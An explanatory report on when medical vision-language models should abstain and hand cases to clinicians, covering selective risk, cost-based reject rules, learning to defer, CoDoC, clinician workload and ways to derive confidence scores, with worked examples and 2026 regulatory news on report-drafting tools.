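# When a medical vision-language model should abstain and hand off to a clinician

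## What it means for a medical vision-language model to abstain

A medical vision-language model (VLM) takes text and medical images, such as X-rays, scans or photographs of the skin, and responds in text. Some of its answers will be wrong, so a hospital using one must decide which answers to accept and which cases to send to a clinician. The full rule for this decision, called a deferral policy, specifies what the hospital scores, where the threshold lies, who receives the case, what that person sees and how fast they must act. Much of the clinical evidence on deferral policies comes from image classifiers and text-only language models, and only part of it applies to VLMs.

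### From one X-ray to an answer in words

A 70-year-old woman with a fever and a cough has a chest X-ray. It shows a little fluid around the left lung (a pleural effusion) and a hazy patch low in the right lung. A VLM can answer a question about the X-ray, such as "No" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" (air between the lung and the chest wall). It can name a diagnosis, such as "right lower lobe pneumonia". It can also draft the report that a radiologist would otherwise dictate: "Small left pleural effusion, larger than before. Patchy opacity in the right lower lobe, likely pneumonia. No pneumothorax. Heart size normal."

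An image classifier instead gives the same film a score for every disease on a fixed list, for example 0.81 for effusion, 0.64 for pneumonia and 0.02 for pneumothorax. The scores may be badly off, but even the diseases that the classifier rates as absent have one, so a hospital can set a threshold for each disease.

Free text is harder to score. A language model writes in fragments called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token, so its probabilities apply to wordings rather than findings. "Small left effusion" and "trace fluid at the left base" mean much the same thing, but the probability is split between them. A long sentence also usually gets a lower probability than a short one just because of its length. A single sentence can claim that there is fluid, that it is on the left, that there is little of it and that it has grown, and one number for the whole sentence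 cannot show which claim is doubtful. The most serious problem is that if the draft never mentions a disease, there are no words to score for it. Another measure is stated confidence, the number a model writes when asked how sure it is, which is easy to obtain but may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

Bundling findings into one report also makes these tools harder to validate. Most radiology software has had to be tested on only one finding at a time, whereas a drafted report could contain any of thousands, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026). Louis Blankemeier, who runs the report-drafting company Cognita, told Palmer that testing every finding would be infeasible, and each finding has its own location, severity and change since the last image. Small error rates also add up across findings. If a tool assessed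 41 findings per film, got each right 99% of the time and made its errors independently, about one film in three would have at least one mistake (1 − 0.99⁴¹ ≈ 0.34). Real errors probably cluster in difficult films, which would lower that share, but accuracy per report would still be lower than accuracy per finding.

### Abstaining, asking and deferring

Abstention means that the model, or a rule around it, withholds an answer. Deferral, or handoff, is abstention in which the case passes to a named clinician, who decides. A screen that reads "unable to interpret" is an abstention, but it is a deferral only if a particular clinician now has the film. The model might instead ask for more information, such as a side view or last month's film, before it answers. The case then stays open while somebody fetches the missing item, so a policy that allows such requests also needs a time limit after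 which the case goes to a clinician.

In practice, most abstention has to come from the rule rather than the model. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight VLMs whether each of 3,888 single brain MRI slices showed a tumor or other gross abnormality. Six of the models answered essentially every slice. The team counted a reply as deferred if it was "UNSURE", contained no readable choice, or hit the length limit during reasoning. Qwen3.6-27B answered only 66.8% of slices with a limit of 2,048 tokens but more than 99% with a limit of 8,192, so at the lower limit a third of the cases would have gone to a clinician because of a software setting.

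A hospital can withhold a model's output on a whole case or on only part of it, such as the answer to one question (the model may comment on fluid but not on whether a nodule looks malignant), everything about one finding, or a single sentence of a draft report. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten report-drafting models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. Sentences that give a size or position are therefore natural candidates for withholding.

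Withholding smaller units keeps more of the draft but creates a risk that whole-case deferral avoids. If a rule deletes the sentence about the effusion, the rest still looks like a complete report, and a reader may take the omission for a normal result. A withheld finding therefore needs a visible mark in its place. The choice of unit also affects how much the system appears to handle. If it withholds one sentence from a ten-sentence draft, it has kept 90% of its sentences but, if only an intact draft counts, none of its cases. A figure for how much a tool "handles" therefore means little unless the vendor specifies the unit.

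Hospitals can put a clinician in different places around the model, and three arrangements recur.

Under autonomous use, the model's answer stands and no human reads the image. Some proposals would let software clear normal mammograms this way. The radiologist Kim Sung-hyun expressed a similar hope at the July 2026 launch of M4CXR, a Korean report-drafting tool. Kim said that 95 of 100 films from health check-ups are normal, so a radiologist would have only five to look at if software filtered out the normal ones, as 조 reported in *촤우식 딥노이드 "의료 AI 선도기업 될 것"…M4CXR 상용화가 출발점* (2026). Kim added that the tool needs further development.

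Under full review, a clinician checks every draft against the image and signs the result. Blankemeier described the radiologist's job as shifting from dictation to "QA-ing, making edits, and reviewing statements". Abstention has a smaller role here because a clinician looks at every image anyway. It spares the radiologist drafts that would take longer to correct than writing the report from scratch. It also gives fewer opportunities for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or its lack of one, despite other available evidence.

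Under selective display, the system shows only the outputs that pass a threshold, and a clinician reads the remaining cases from scratch. The hospital still has to decide whether a clinician also reviews the displayed outputs. If five in every hundred of these are wrong, all five errors reach patients unless a reviewing clinician catches them.

### Measuring a rule that abstains

Two numbers describe what a threshold does. Write c for the confidence attached to an answer and τ for the threshold, and let the rule accept every answer with c ≥ τ. Then:

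coverage = (answers with c ≥ τ) ÷ (all cases)

selective risk = (wrong answers with c ≥ τ) ÷ (answers with c ≥ τ)

Coverage is the share of cases in which the model's answer is accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among accepted answers. The error budget is the highest selective risk the deploying institution will tolerate, which it fixes in advance.

Suppose a VLM answers "Is there a pleural effusion?" for ten films and gets seven right. The table gives two invented confidence scores for each answer.

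| Film | Answer | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 98% |
| 3 | right | 80% | 97% |
| 4 | right | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | right | 60% | 95% |
| 6 | right | 80% | 94% |
| 7 | wrong | 60% | 93% |
| 8 | right | 60% | 92% |
| 9 | wrong | 80% | 91% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 90% |

With a threshold of 94% on score B, the rule accepts films 1 to 6, and the model is right on all of them, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is zero. Lowering the threshold to 92% adds films 7 and 8, which raises coverage to 80% and selective risk to one in eight, or 12.5%. Accepting every film raises selective risk to 30%. A hospital that allows a selective risk of at most 10% could get at most 60% coverage with score B.

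Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If every correct answer is paired with every wrong one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Score B orders all but one correctly (film 8 scores below film 7), so its AUROC is 20/21, or 0.95. Score A orders 8 pairs correctly and ties on 10, so its AUROC is (8 + 10/2)/21 = 13/21, or 0.62.

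Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. With perfect calibration, 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are right. Score A does better than score B on this measure, which reverses their earlier order. Score A gives five films 80% confidence, and four of those answers are right. It gives another five 60%, and three are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Score B's confidence averages 94.5%, but only 70% of the answers are right.

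So A, the well-calibrated score, sorts the films poorly. Its lowest possible error rate is 20%, from accepting the five films scored at 80%, one of which is wrong, so no threshold on A meets a 10% error budget. B sorts the films well, but its scores are misleading if taken literally. A hospital that accepted every answer scored at 90% or above, expecting at most one error in ten, would accept all ten films and get three errors. B is easier to fix, since a hospital can compare its scores with known outcomes and relabel them. Relabelling does not help A because, as Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out, the coverage available at a given error budget depends only on the order in which a score ranks the cases, so any recalibration that preserves the order leaves coverage unchanged.

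Their own results show how poorly a model's stated confidence can order its answers. On 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a brain tumor, they tried every possible threshold on each model's stated confidence, with the outcomes already known. At an error budget of 5%, no threshold let any of the eight models keep a single slice. At 10%, Gemma-4-12B kept 24.4% of the slices, and none of the others kept more than 2.5%. Ties made selection harder, because most of the models gave the same figure, such as 90%, to hundreds of slices, and a threshold cannot separate slices with the same figure. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and they saw one slice at a time, whereas a radiologist would scroll through the whole scan, so the results don't indicate how the strongest systems would perform. They do show that a model can attach a confident number to every answer and still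 give a hospital almost no basis for choosing which answers to accept.

Selective risk can also be low when a program makes serious errors. In Kim's 100 check-up films, a program that called every film normal would have full coverage and a selective risk of only 5%, but it would miss every sick patient. An error budget therefore needs to specify which errors it counts.

Searching for the best threshold after seeing the outcomes, as with the ten films, also makes the system look better than it is. A hospital should instead choose the threshold on a calibration set, which is a set of labelled local cases kept out of training. With enough such cases, it can obtain a certified threshold, which comes with a statistical bound on selective risk for future cases like those in the calibration set. The bound may no longer hold after a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was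 tuned on and those it now receives. A new scanner can cause such a shift, and so can a change in case mix, the proportions of diseases, severities and patient groups among the cases seen. A hospital can check for a shift before any patient is affected by running a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from those giving care.

### Report-drafting models in late 2026

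In the United States, the best-known report drafters have a breakthrough device designation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The designation gives a company more regular contact with the agency, some flexibility in trial design and prioritized review, but it does not authorize the company to market the device. Nearly 1,300 products have one, according to Palmer. Only 16% of designated devices have gone on to receive marketing authorization, according to a company release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), which announced another designation for report drafting at the end of November.

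Cognita's chest X-ray model, a VLM that drafts reports for a radiologist to review and finalize, received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation in March 2026. The company's preliminary internal data showed an 18% gain in reading efficiency and improvements of 16% to 65% in the detection of various findings, according to Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*. A deferral policy would need the drafts' error rate, which neither figure provides.

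Aidoc, a larger radiology AI company, followed in June with First Read. Aidoc aims to draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings, as Reuter wrote in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (2026), but the designation covers only four life-threatening ones, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). First Read shares its underlying architecture with Triage, an Aidoc product that the FDA has cleared to flag abdominal CT scans for earlier attention. That clearance is not evidence that the sentences in a drafted chest report are correct. The FDA has also cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth that uses a foundation model (a large, broadly trained model), according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), but that tool detects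 and localizes suspected abnormalities and does not draft the report.

In June 2026 radiology practices were already using the drafting tools without FDA authorization, in research studies approved by institutional review boards, the ethics committees for research on people. Palmer lists among them practices of Radiology Partners, which owns Cognita, and customers of Aidoc. One Aidoc customer, Hartford HealthCare, was about to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. As of the start of December, neither Cognita nor Aidoc appears to have announced an FDA authorization for its drafting tool. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) covers a discussion paper in which the agency was still asking in August how it should regulate generative AI devices.

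South Korea has moved faster. On April 1, 2026, its regulator approved AIRead-CXR, from the start-up Soombit AI, as a Class 3 device. The tool drafts a report on at least 57 kinds of finding within one or two seconds, and the radiologist can review and edit the draft in the hospital's existing image system (백, *숨빗AI, 시리즈A·스케일업 팁스로 150억원 확보…"CT·MRI 판독 AI 확장"*, 2026). In June the regulator approved Deepnoid's M4CXR, which covers 41 types of finding. The company's evidence was a retrospective trial at several hospitals, in which the drafts' rate of incorrect diagnoses was no worse than that of radiologists' reports (Kim, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*, 2026). By September Deepnoid had contracts with three national university hospitals. Kim's *DEEPNOID Inc. Supplies AI X-Ray Report Generation Solution* (2026) reports the latest one.

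Deepnoid put agreement with specialists' reports at 96.6% for M4CXR's drafts and 97.6% for radiologists. Kim Sung-hyun, the radiologist at the product's launch, had pressed for one of its features and was there to present its merits, but thought the true figure for the drafts was somewhat lower. Kim compared the tool's skill at pinpointing abnormalities to that of a second- or third-year resident. According to 조, Kim also told the audience that the law did not yet settle who is liable for an accident or how to treat a missed finding. These legal gaps would matter most for the 95 normal films that Kim hoped radiologists could one day skip.

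## When a handoff is worth its cost

Sending a case to a clinician uses time that other patients need, and the clinician may get the case wrong too. A handoff is worth making only if it lowers the total expected harm. To work that out, a hospital needs to estimate how much harm each kind of error causes, how much harm comes from taking the clinician's time away from other patients, and how often the clinician errs.

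### Chow's reject rule

The usual starting point is a rule that C. K. Chow, who had earlier worked on character recognition, published in 1970. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss, which is the cost of each possible error multiplied by its probability and added up. It gives that answer if the expected loss is below the cost of rejecting the case. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, write the rule for any set of costs:

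r*(x) = min over ŷ of Σ p(y | x) ℓ(y, ŷ)

answer if r*(x) < ε, reject if r*(x) > ε

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the true condition is y given the image x, ℓ(y, ŷ) is the loss from answering ŷ when the truth is y, and ε is the loss from a rejection.

If every error costs 1, the expected loss from answering is the probability of being wrong. The rule Hellman and Raviv give in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970) is to reject whenever the most likely class has a probability below a threshold, which depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. With two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2, the system answers "disease" above 80%, answers "no disease" below 20% and rejects everything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that 88% and 96% lead to the same answer, so a system only has to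 place each case on the correct side of the thresholds.

Rejection can also cost too much to ever be worthwhile. With two classes and equal error costs, the likelier answer is wrong at most half the time, so rejecting never lowers the expected cost if a rejection costs more than half as much as an error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, makes the same point about fixed costs in general.

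### Adding the clinician's errors

Chow's rule assigns the same fixed penalty to every rejection. That would suit a clinician who was always right, but real clinicians miss disease and raise false alarms.

Suppose that missing a disease costs 100, a false alarm costs 5 and a clinician's read costs 2, all on an invented scale. The clinician misses 10% of disease and wrongly flags 5% of healthy cases. If the disease probability is p, the three options have these expected costs:

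answer "normal": 100p

answer "abnormal": 5(1 − p)

hand off: 2 + 0.10 × 100p + 0.05 × 5(1 − p) = 2.25 + 9.75p

| Disease probability | "Normal" | "Abnormal" | Hand off to this clinician | Hand off to a perfect clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 4.95 | 2.35 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 4.75 | 2.74 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 4.50 | 3.23 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 30.00 | 3.50 | 5.18 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 70.00 | 1.50 | 9.08 | 2.00 |

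Handing off has a lower expected loss than answering "normal" when 2.25 + 9.75p < 100p, which means p is above about 2.5%. It has a lower expected loss than answering "abnormal" when 2.25 + 9.75p < 5(1 − p), which means p is below about 18.6%. The model should therefore hand off when p is between these two thresholds and answer otherwise. With a perfect clinician, the handoff range would be 2% to 60%.

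The handoff range narrows mostly at its upper edge. Near the lower edge, few patients have the disease, so the clinician can miss only a few cases. At a 30% probability of disease, the clinician's misses alone have an average cost of 3 per case. That is almost as much as the 3.5 for calling every such patient abnormal, which avoids misses entirely.

This result depends on false alarms doing little harm, as is the case if "abnormal" leads to a safe follow-up test. If "abnormal" led straight to an operation, the harm from a false alarm might be 50, and the band would run from about 4.9% to 79%.

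The example also assumes that accepted answers go out without a human check, that a clinician is always free to take a handoff, and that waiting does no harm. It uses the same clinician error rates at every p, although films that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. It also assumes that a handoff doesn't affect the clinician's judgement, but Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* that clinicians who knew a model had abstained missed more diagnoses.

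### Where the prices and probabilities come from

Franc and colleagues note that it is hard to assign a loss to a rejection when it is measured in different units from an error, such as minutes of a radiologist's time against a missed cancer. One way to set the losses is to infer them from choices a hospital already makes. In the example, the two answers have the same expected loss at a disease probability of 4.8%. A hospital that recalls every patient above that level when no clinician is available to look accepts about 20 false alarms to avoid one miss. Assigning a read a loss of 2 means that the hospital would use up to 50 reads to prevent one miss.

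A hospital that can't agree on how to weigh errors against handoffs can limit selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. All three hand off cases where the model's expected loss is above a cut-off, and they differ only in how they set that cut-off.

Their proof assumes that every rejection has the same loss, so it does not apply when the clinician can make mistakes. In the example, if the model answers, the expected loss is 3.5 for a film with a 30% probability of disease and 3 for a film with a 3% probability. Sorting by the model's expected loss would send the 30% film to the clinician first, but handing off that film increases expected loss, while handing off the 3% film reduces it slightly. Films should instead be sorted by the expected loss of the model's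 best answer minus the expected loss of the handoff.

For a VLM, estimating p is the harder problem, and the model's stated confidence can't simply be used as p. In the brain MRI study by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues, Gemma-4-12B's mean stated confidence was 97% for "yes" answers and 90.5% for "no" answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Taken literally, a "no" at 90.5% means a disease probability of 9.5%, and the example's rule would hand the slice to a clinician. But at least 54% of every model's "no" answers on the glioma slices were wrong, and at a disease probability of 54% the same rule would call the slice abnormal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy.

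In a drafted report, one clinician read can settle several findings. Suppose a film has three possible findings, each with a probability of 1.2% and the same costs as before. For each finding, answering "normal" costs 1.2 and handing off costs about 2.4, so a rule applied to each finding separately would accept all three "normal" answers. Together, those answers cost 3.6, while a single read of the film costs 2 plus about 1.1 for the clinician's expected errors. The film should therefore go to the clinician even though no single finding justifies a handoff.

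### Learning to defer

Instead of estimating the clinician's error rates by hand, a system can learn from past decisions where the clinician does better than the model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this learning to defer. Their training objective, with a charge for each handoff, is to minimize

Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × clinician's loss + s × γ]

over the training cases, where s is 1 if the case goes to the clinician and 0 if the model answers, and γ is the charge. If the clinician's loss is the same on every case, the last two terms merge into a single constant and the objective becomes the older one, with a fixed price for rejection.

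Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A model trained only to reject uncertain cases would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting such melanomas, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best rule when all errors count equally and the clinician's time is free: hand off whenever the clinician is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. Their framework also allows a charge for the clinician's time. Standard training methods cannot minimize the number of errors directly, so they used a smoother substitute. They gave the classifier one extra output, "defer", and set the loss on each training case to

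−log P(correct diagnosis) − m × log P(defer)

where m is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 if not. On a case that the clinician got wrong, the second term disappears, so the model can lower its loss only by learning the diagnosis. On a case that the clinician got right, a higher probability of deferring also lowers the loss. A model with limited capacity can therefore concentrate on cases that the clinician finds difficult.

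Estimating m requires a clinician's decision on the same image and a correct diagnosis from a separate source, such as a biopsy. Hospital archives hold many radiologists' reports, but if the same report is used as both the decision and the correct diagnosis, the radiologist appears never to err. In the worked example, that mistake would raise the top of the band from 18.6% to 60%.

Collecting clinicians' decisions is expensive, so researchers have often simulated them, as Mozannar and Sontag did in their chest X-ray experiment. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' reads of 324 chest X-rays. Ordinary learning to defer was 92.0% accurate, the same as the AI model alone, while the radiologists were 91.9% accurate alone and 92.3% accurate with AI assistance. Adding a third option, handing the X-ray to a radiologist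 along with the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to the radiologists.

That is a large gain, but the system did just as well when it received only the name of the finding, not the image. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning who should handle which findings, which a hospital could write down as a short list. Accuracy also weights misses and false alarms equally.

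Up to ten radiologists had read the films in this experiment, in varying combinations. Each had read too few to train a separate system, so Sun and colleagues pooled their judgements and treated them as one radiologist's. Pooling hides the individual strengths that learning to defer is meant to use, but a system trained on one person can fail when somebody else takes over. If the clinician in the worked example were replaced by one who missed 20% of disease, the top of the handoff band should fall from 18.6% to 11.1%. Under the old rule, a case at 15% would still go to the replacement, at an expected cost of 5.2, compared with 4.25 for answering "abnormal".

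Madras and colleagues argued that data from many decision-makers could be enough, since people tend to share patterns of error. Others have tried to adapt the system to each new expert. *MPD²-Router* (2026), which routes glaucoma cases among several experts, describes a 2024 method that learns to adjust to experts whose decisions were not in the training data.

Learned deferral can also be unstable when the clinician stays the same. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned methods with five that set a threshold on the model's uncertainty, using about 101,000 retinal photographs. Small changes in the deferral cost caused large changes in how many images the learned systems deferred. One of them had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Several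 of the uncertainty methods did better, although a small change in the threshold made some of them defer every image. The comparison scored only the images that the models kept, so it doesn't show whether clinicians would have done better on the rest.

### CoDoC, an add-on to a fixed model

Hospitals usually cannot retrain a commercial model, so they cannot train the model and the deferral rule together. CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. A small separate program uses the model's confidence score to decide whether to use the model's answer or send the image through the usual clinical process. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described the method in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023.

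To tune the program, the team needed the model's score for each case, the clinicians' decision, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or sputum test. The team used these to estimate whether the clinicians or the model did better at each score, and set the program to defer wherever the clinicians did better. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled the balance between sensitivity (the share of disease found) and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared). The team also smoothed its estimates, because when the tuning data contain few cancers, many thresholds fit equally well, some by luck. Smoothing helped with the smallest tuning sets but made almost no difference with large ones.

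The table gives sensitivity and specificity, in percent, for four of the comparisons. The tuberculosis (TB) systems use chest X-rays to identify who needs a sputum test.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | CoDoC | Human reads per case with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers plus arbitration | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 | 0.7 (was 2.1) |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 | 0.47 (was 1) |
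| TB in Bangladesh, system 1 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 90.9 / 65.6 | 90.5 / 68.3 | 0.34 (was 1) |
| TB in Bangladesh, system 3 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 | 0.26 (was 1) |

On the UK test set of 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer, this version of CoDoC would have cut recalls for further assessment from 48 to 41 per 1,000 while finding as many cancers as double reading. The US result is less certain because its test set had only about 30 cancers. For UK readers whose decisions were not used to tune it, CoDoC improved sensitivity by 5.4 percentage points and specificity by 0.9 on average, which gives some reassurance that it would still help after staff change.

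For two of the five TB systems, CoDoC brought no significant gain. To test whether any rule based on the systems' confidence scores could have helped, the team allowed the rule up to ten separate deferral ranges and fitted it directly to the test cases. Even with this advantage, the rule did little better than the systems alone, which were already much more accurate than the radiologists. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it builds a handoff.

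All of these results come from simulations using past decisions, and most of the team worked at Google. The models were classifiers that gave one score per case. A VLM could replace them if it answered questions like "Is there a pleural effusion?" with a usable score. If it drafted reports instead, the hospital would first have to split each report into findings, then collect a score, a clinician's decision and a reliable diagnosis for each finding.

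### Deferral with language models and VLMs

Research on language models has often placed a second model between the first one and the clinician. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a cheap model for routine questions, a larger one for harder questions and a human expert when the answer is still too uncertain. One policy determines whether the larger model should answer again, and another determines when to call the expert. Both can adjust as feedback arrives.

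*L2D-Clinical* (2026) sorts clinical texts into categories and hands some of them off to GPT-5-nano rather than to a clinician. Its test sets had only 500 and 279 texts, and a related model, GPT-5.2, helped produce the reference labels for one set, which may have inflated GPT-5-nano's measured accuracy. A larger model is another option for handoff, with its own price and error rate. It may be far cheaper than a clinician's read, but it is less useful if it repeats the smaller model's mistakes.

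Researchers have also tried to get VLMs to produce the probability needed for a cost rule. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, built a medical model that takes an image and a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Its calibration error was up to ten times lower than that of a text-writing version trained on the same images, at similar accuracy, except that it was worse at counting blood cells. Each task was tested on 200 cases or fewer. A model like this could supply p for a question about a single finding, but Tang and Chen excluded free-form reports because they have no list of options to score.

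### When clinicians have limited time

The worked example sets the cost of a read at 2 no matter how many cases the model hands off. In practice, radiologists are short of time. Demand for imaging rose by 8% in 2024 while the radiologist workforce grew by 4.7%, according to Royal College of Radiologists figures that Harrison.ai quotes in its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026).

Suppose a clinician can read only two of five films, with disease probabilities of 3%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%. At the example's costs, a handoff saves 0.46, 2.01, 1.28 and 0.54 on the first four and loses 1.68 on the last, so the clinician should read the films at 5% and 10%. Raising the cost of a read from 2 to 3 would select the same two films, because it narrows the handoff band to 3.6–11.9%. If a read cost more than about 4.05, no film would be worth handing off. Even when reads are left over, the 30% film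 should stay with the model, since handing it off would be a net loss.

A fixed number of clinician reads also sets the model's minimum coverage. With 40 reads available for 200 films, the model has to answer at least 160. If many films have the same score, a cut-off may send clinicians far too many films or far too few. The rule in Franc and colleagues has the model answer a random share of the tied cases. This keeps the workload on target, but the hospital then has to explain to a patient why chance decided whether the model or a clinician read the scan.

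Cases also arrive one at a time, so a hospital can't rank the whole day's films before handing off the first. It can instead set a threshold for how much a clinician's read must be expected to help, and raise it as the queue grows and lower it as the queue clears. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a system learns as it runs when to defer from a language model to congested experts. One drawback of a changing threshold is that the same film may get a clinician's read at 9 a.m. but not at 4 p.m.

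Heavy workloads may also make the clinician less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) builds this into the deferral rule, using earlier data on mammogram readers whose sensitivity fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive reads. With the costs in the worked example and the same false-alarm rate, that decline would narrow the band from 2.9–10.3% at the start of the session to 3.4–7.1% at the end. A rule that ignored fatigue would hand off too many cases late in the session and tire the clinician further.

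Waiting times can rise steeply as a clinician approaches full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and varied reading times, a clinician who can read 12 films an hour and receives 9 takes an average of 20 minutes to return each one, including the wait. If 11 films arrive each hour, the average rises to an hour. The two extra handoffs an hour delay all the other results, and the rule leaves out this delay if it counts only the minutes spent on each film.

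The harm from delay depends on the disease. A slow-growing nodule can usually wait a day, but a large pneumothorax can kill within hours. If each hour of waiting adds 10 to the cost for a patient with the disease, on the example's scale, a one-hour wait adds 10p to the cost of a handoff. This lowers the top of the band to 11.1%, as would doubling the clinician's miss rate. A four-hour wait narrows the band to between 4.5% and 5.0%.

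Those figures mean that a slow handoff does little for urgent cases, not that those cases need a clinician less. A hospital can move urgent cases to the front of the queue, but then routine cases wait longer, and on a busy day some may never be read unless they have a time limit too. It can also reserve a few reads for emergencies, which wastes some of the clinician's time on quiet days. Or it can treat a possible pneumothorax as real until someone reads the film, so that the wait mainly burdens patients who turn out to be healthy.

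## Getting a confidence score from the model

A cost rule needs a probability of disease for each film, and a simple threshold needs at least a number that ranks the model's more reliable answers above its less reliable ones. A VLM's written answer includes neither. Researchers derive a score from the probabilities of the words in the answer, the model's reply to a follow-up question, the variation between repeated answers, or the network's internal state. These methods differ in how much computation and vendor access they require.

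| Score | Model runs per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | 1 or 2 | Text only |
| Probability that the answer is true | 2 | Token probabilities for the second reply |
| Sample agreement | Often 10 or 20 | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | Often 10 or 20 | Text, plus a way to group answers by meaning |
| Spread of embedded answers | Often 10 or 20 | Text, plus a separate encoder |
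| Trained probe | 1 | Internal states, plus labelled cases for training |

### Scores from a single answer

The cheapest scores reuse the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. If an answer has T tokens and the model gave the t-th one a probability of p_t, two common scores are:

average negative log-likelihood = −(1/T) × Σ log p_t

maximum negative log-likelihood = the largest −log p_t in the answer

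A lower negative log-probability means the model was more confident in a token. Averaging this value over the tokens removes the penalty on long sentences, but it can hide a single doubtful word. For example, if a model writes "Left pleural effusion" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.9, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.76 per token, which looks fairly safe. The maximum negative log-probability comes from "Left", which shows that the doubt is about the side. A related score, mean token entropy, measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible tokens at each position, averaged across the sentence.

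For a multiple-choice question, a simpler score is −log p(chosen option), which uses only the token in the reply that names the option.

A model's stated confidence can be divided by 100 to give a score, but the request for it can be worded in many ways. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested several wordings on questions about medical images, including asking the model to reason first and warning it of a penalty. None of them made the stated confidence consistently more accurate.

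A third approach shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the reply "True":

c = p("True" | image, question, proposed answer)

Asking the model an extra question about its confidence doesn't seem to gain much over using the average token likelihood. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compared the methods on five open models and three sets of medical image questions. On a set about CT, MRI and X-ray images, the average token likelihood had an AUROC of 0.659, compared with 0.646 for a true-or-false question and 0.632 for a request to rate the answer from 0 to 100. On a pathology set, the figures were 0.651, 0.561 and 0.573, in the same order. Token likelihood also scored highest on the third set, but only narrowly.

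### Scores from repeated answers

A model can answer the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If the answers disagree, at least one must be wrong.

The film from the start of this report shows a hazy patch low in the right lung. Suppose a VLM answers "What is the most likely cause of the patch?" ten times.

| Meaning | Wordings | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | "Pneumonia" (3), "Right lower lobe pneumonia" (2), "Chest infection" (1) | 6 |
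| Collapsed lung tissue | "Atelectasis" (2), "Partial collapse" (1) | 3 |
| Tumor | "Lung mass" (1) | 1 |

Sample agreement is the share of runs that give the most common answer, here 6/10, or 0.6. Semantic entropy also takes account of how the other runs are distributed. If p_k is the share of runs with meaning k:

semantic entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90

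The entropy is zero when all ten runs agree and log 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ. If the four runs that didn't output pneumonia had all output atelectasis, the entropy would be 0.67, and if they had output four different diagnoses, it would be 1.23. Sample agreement would be 0.6 in both cases.

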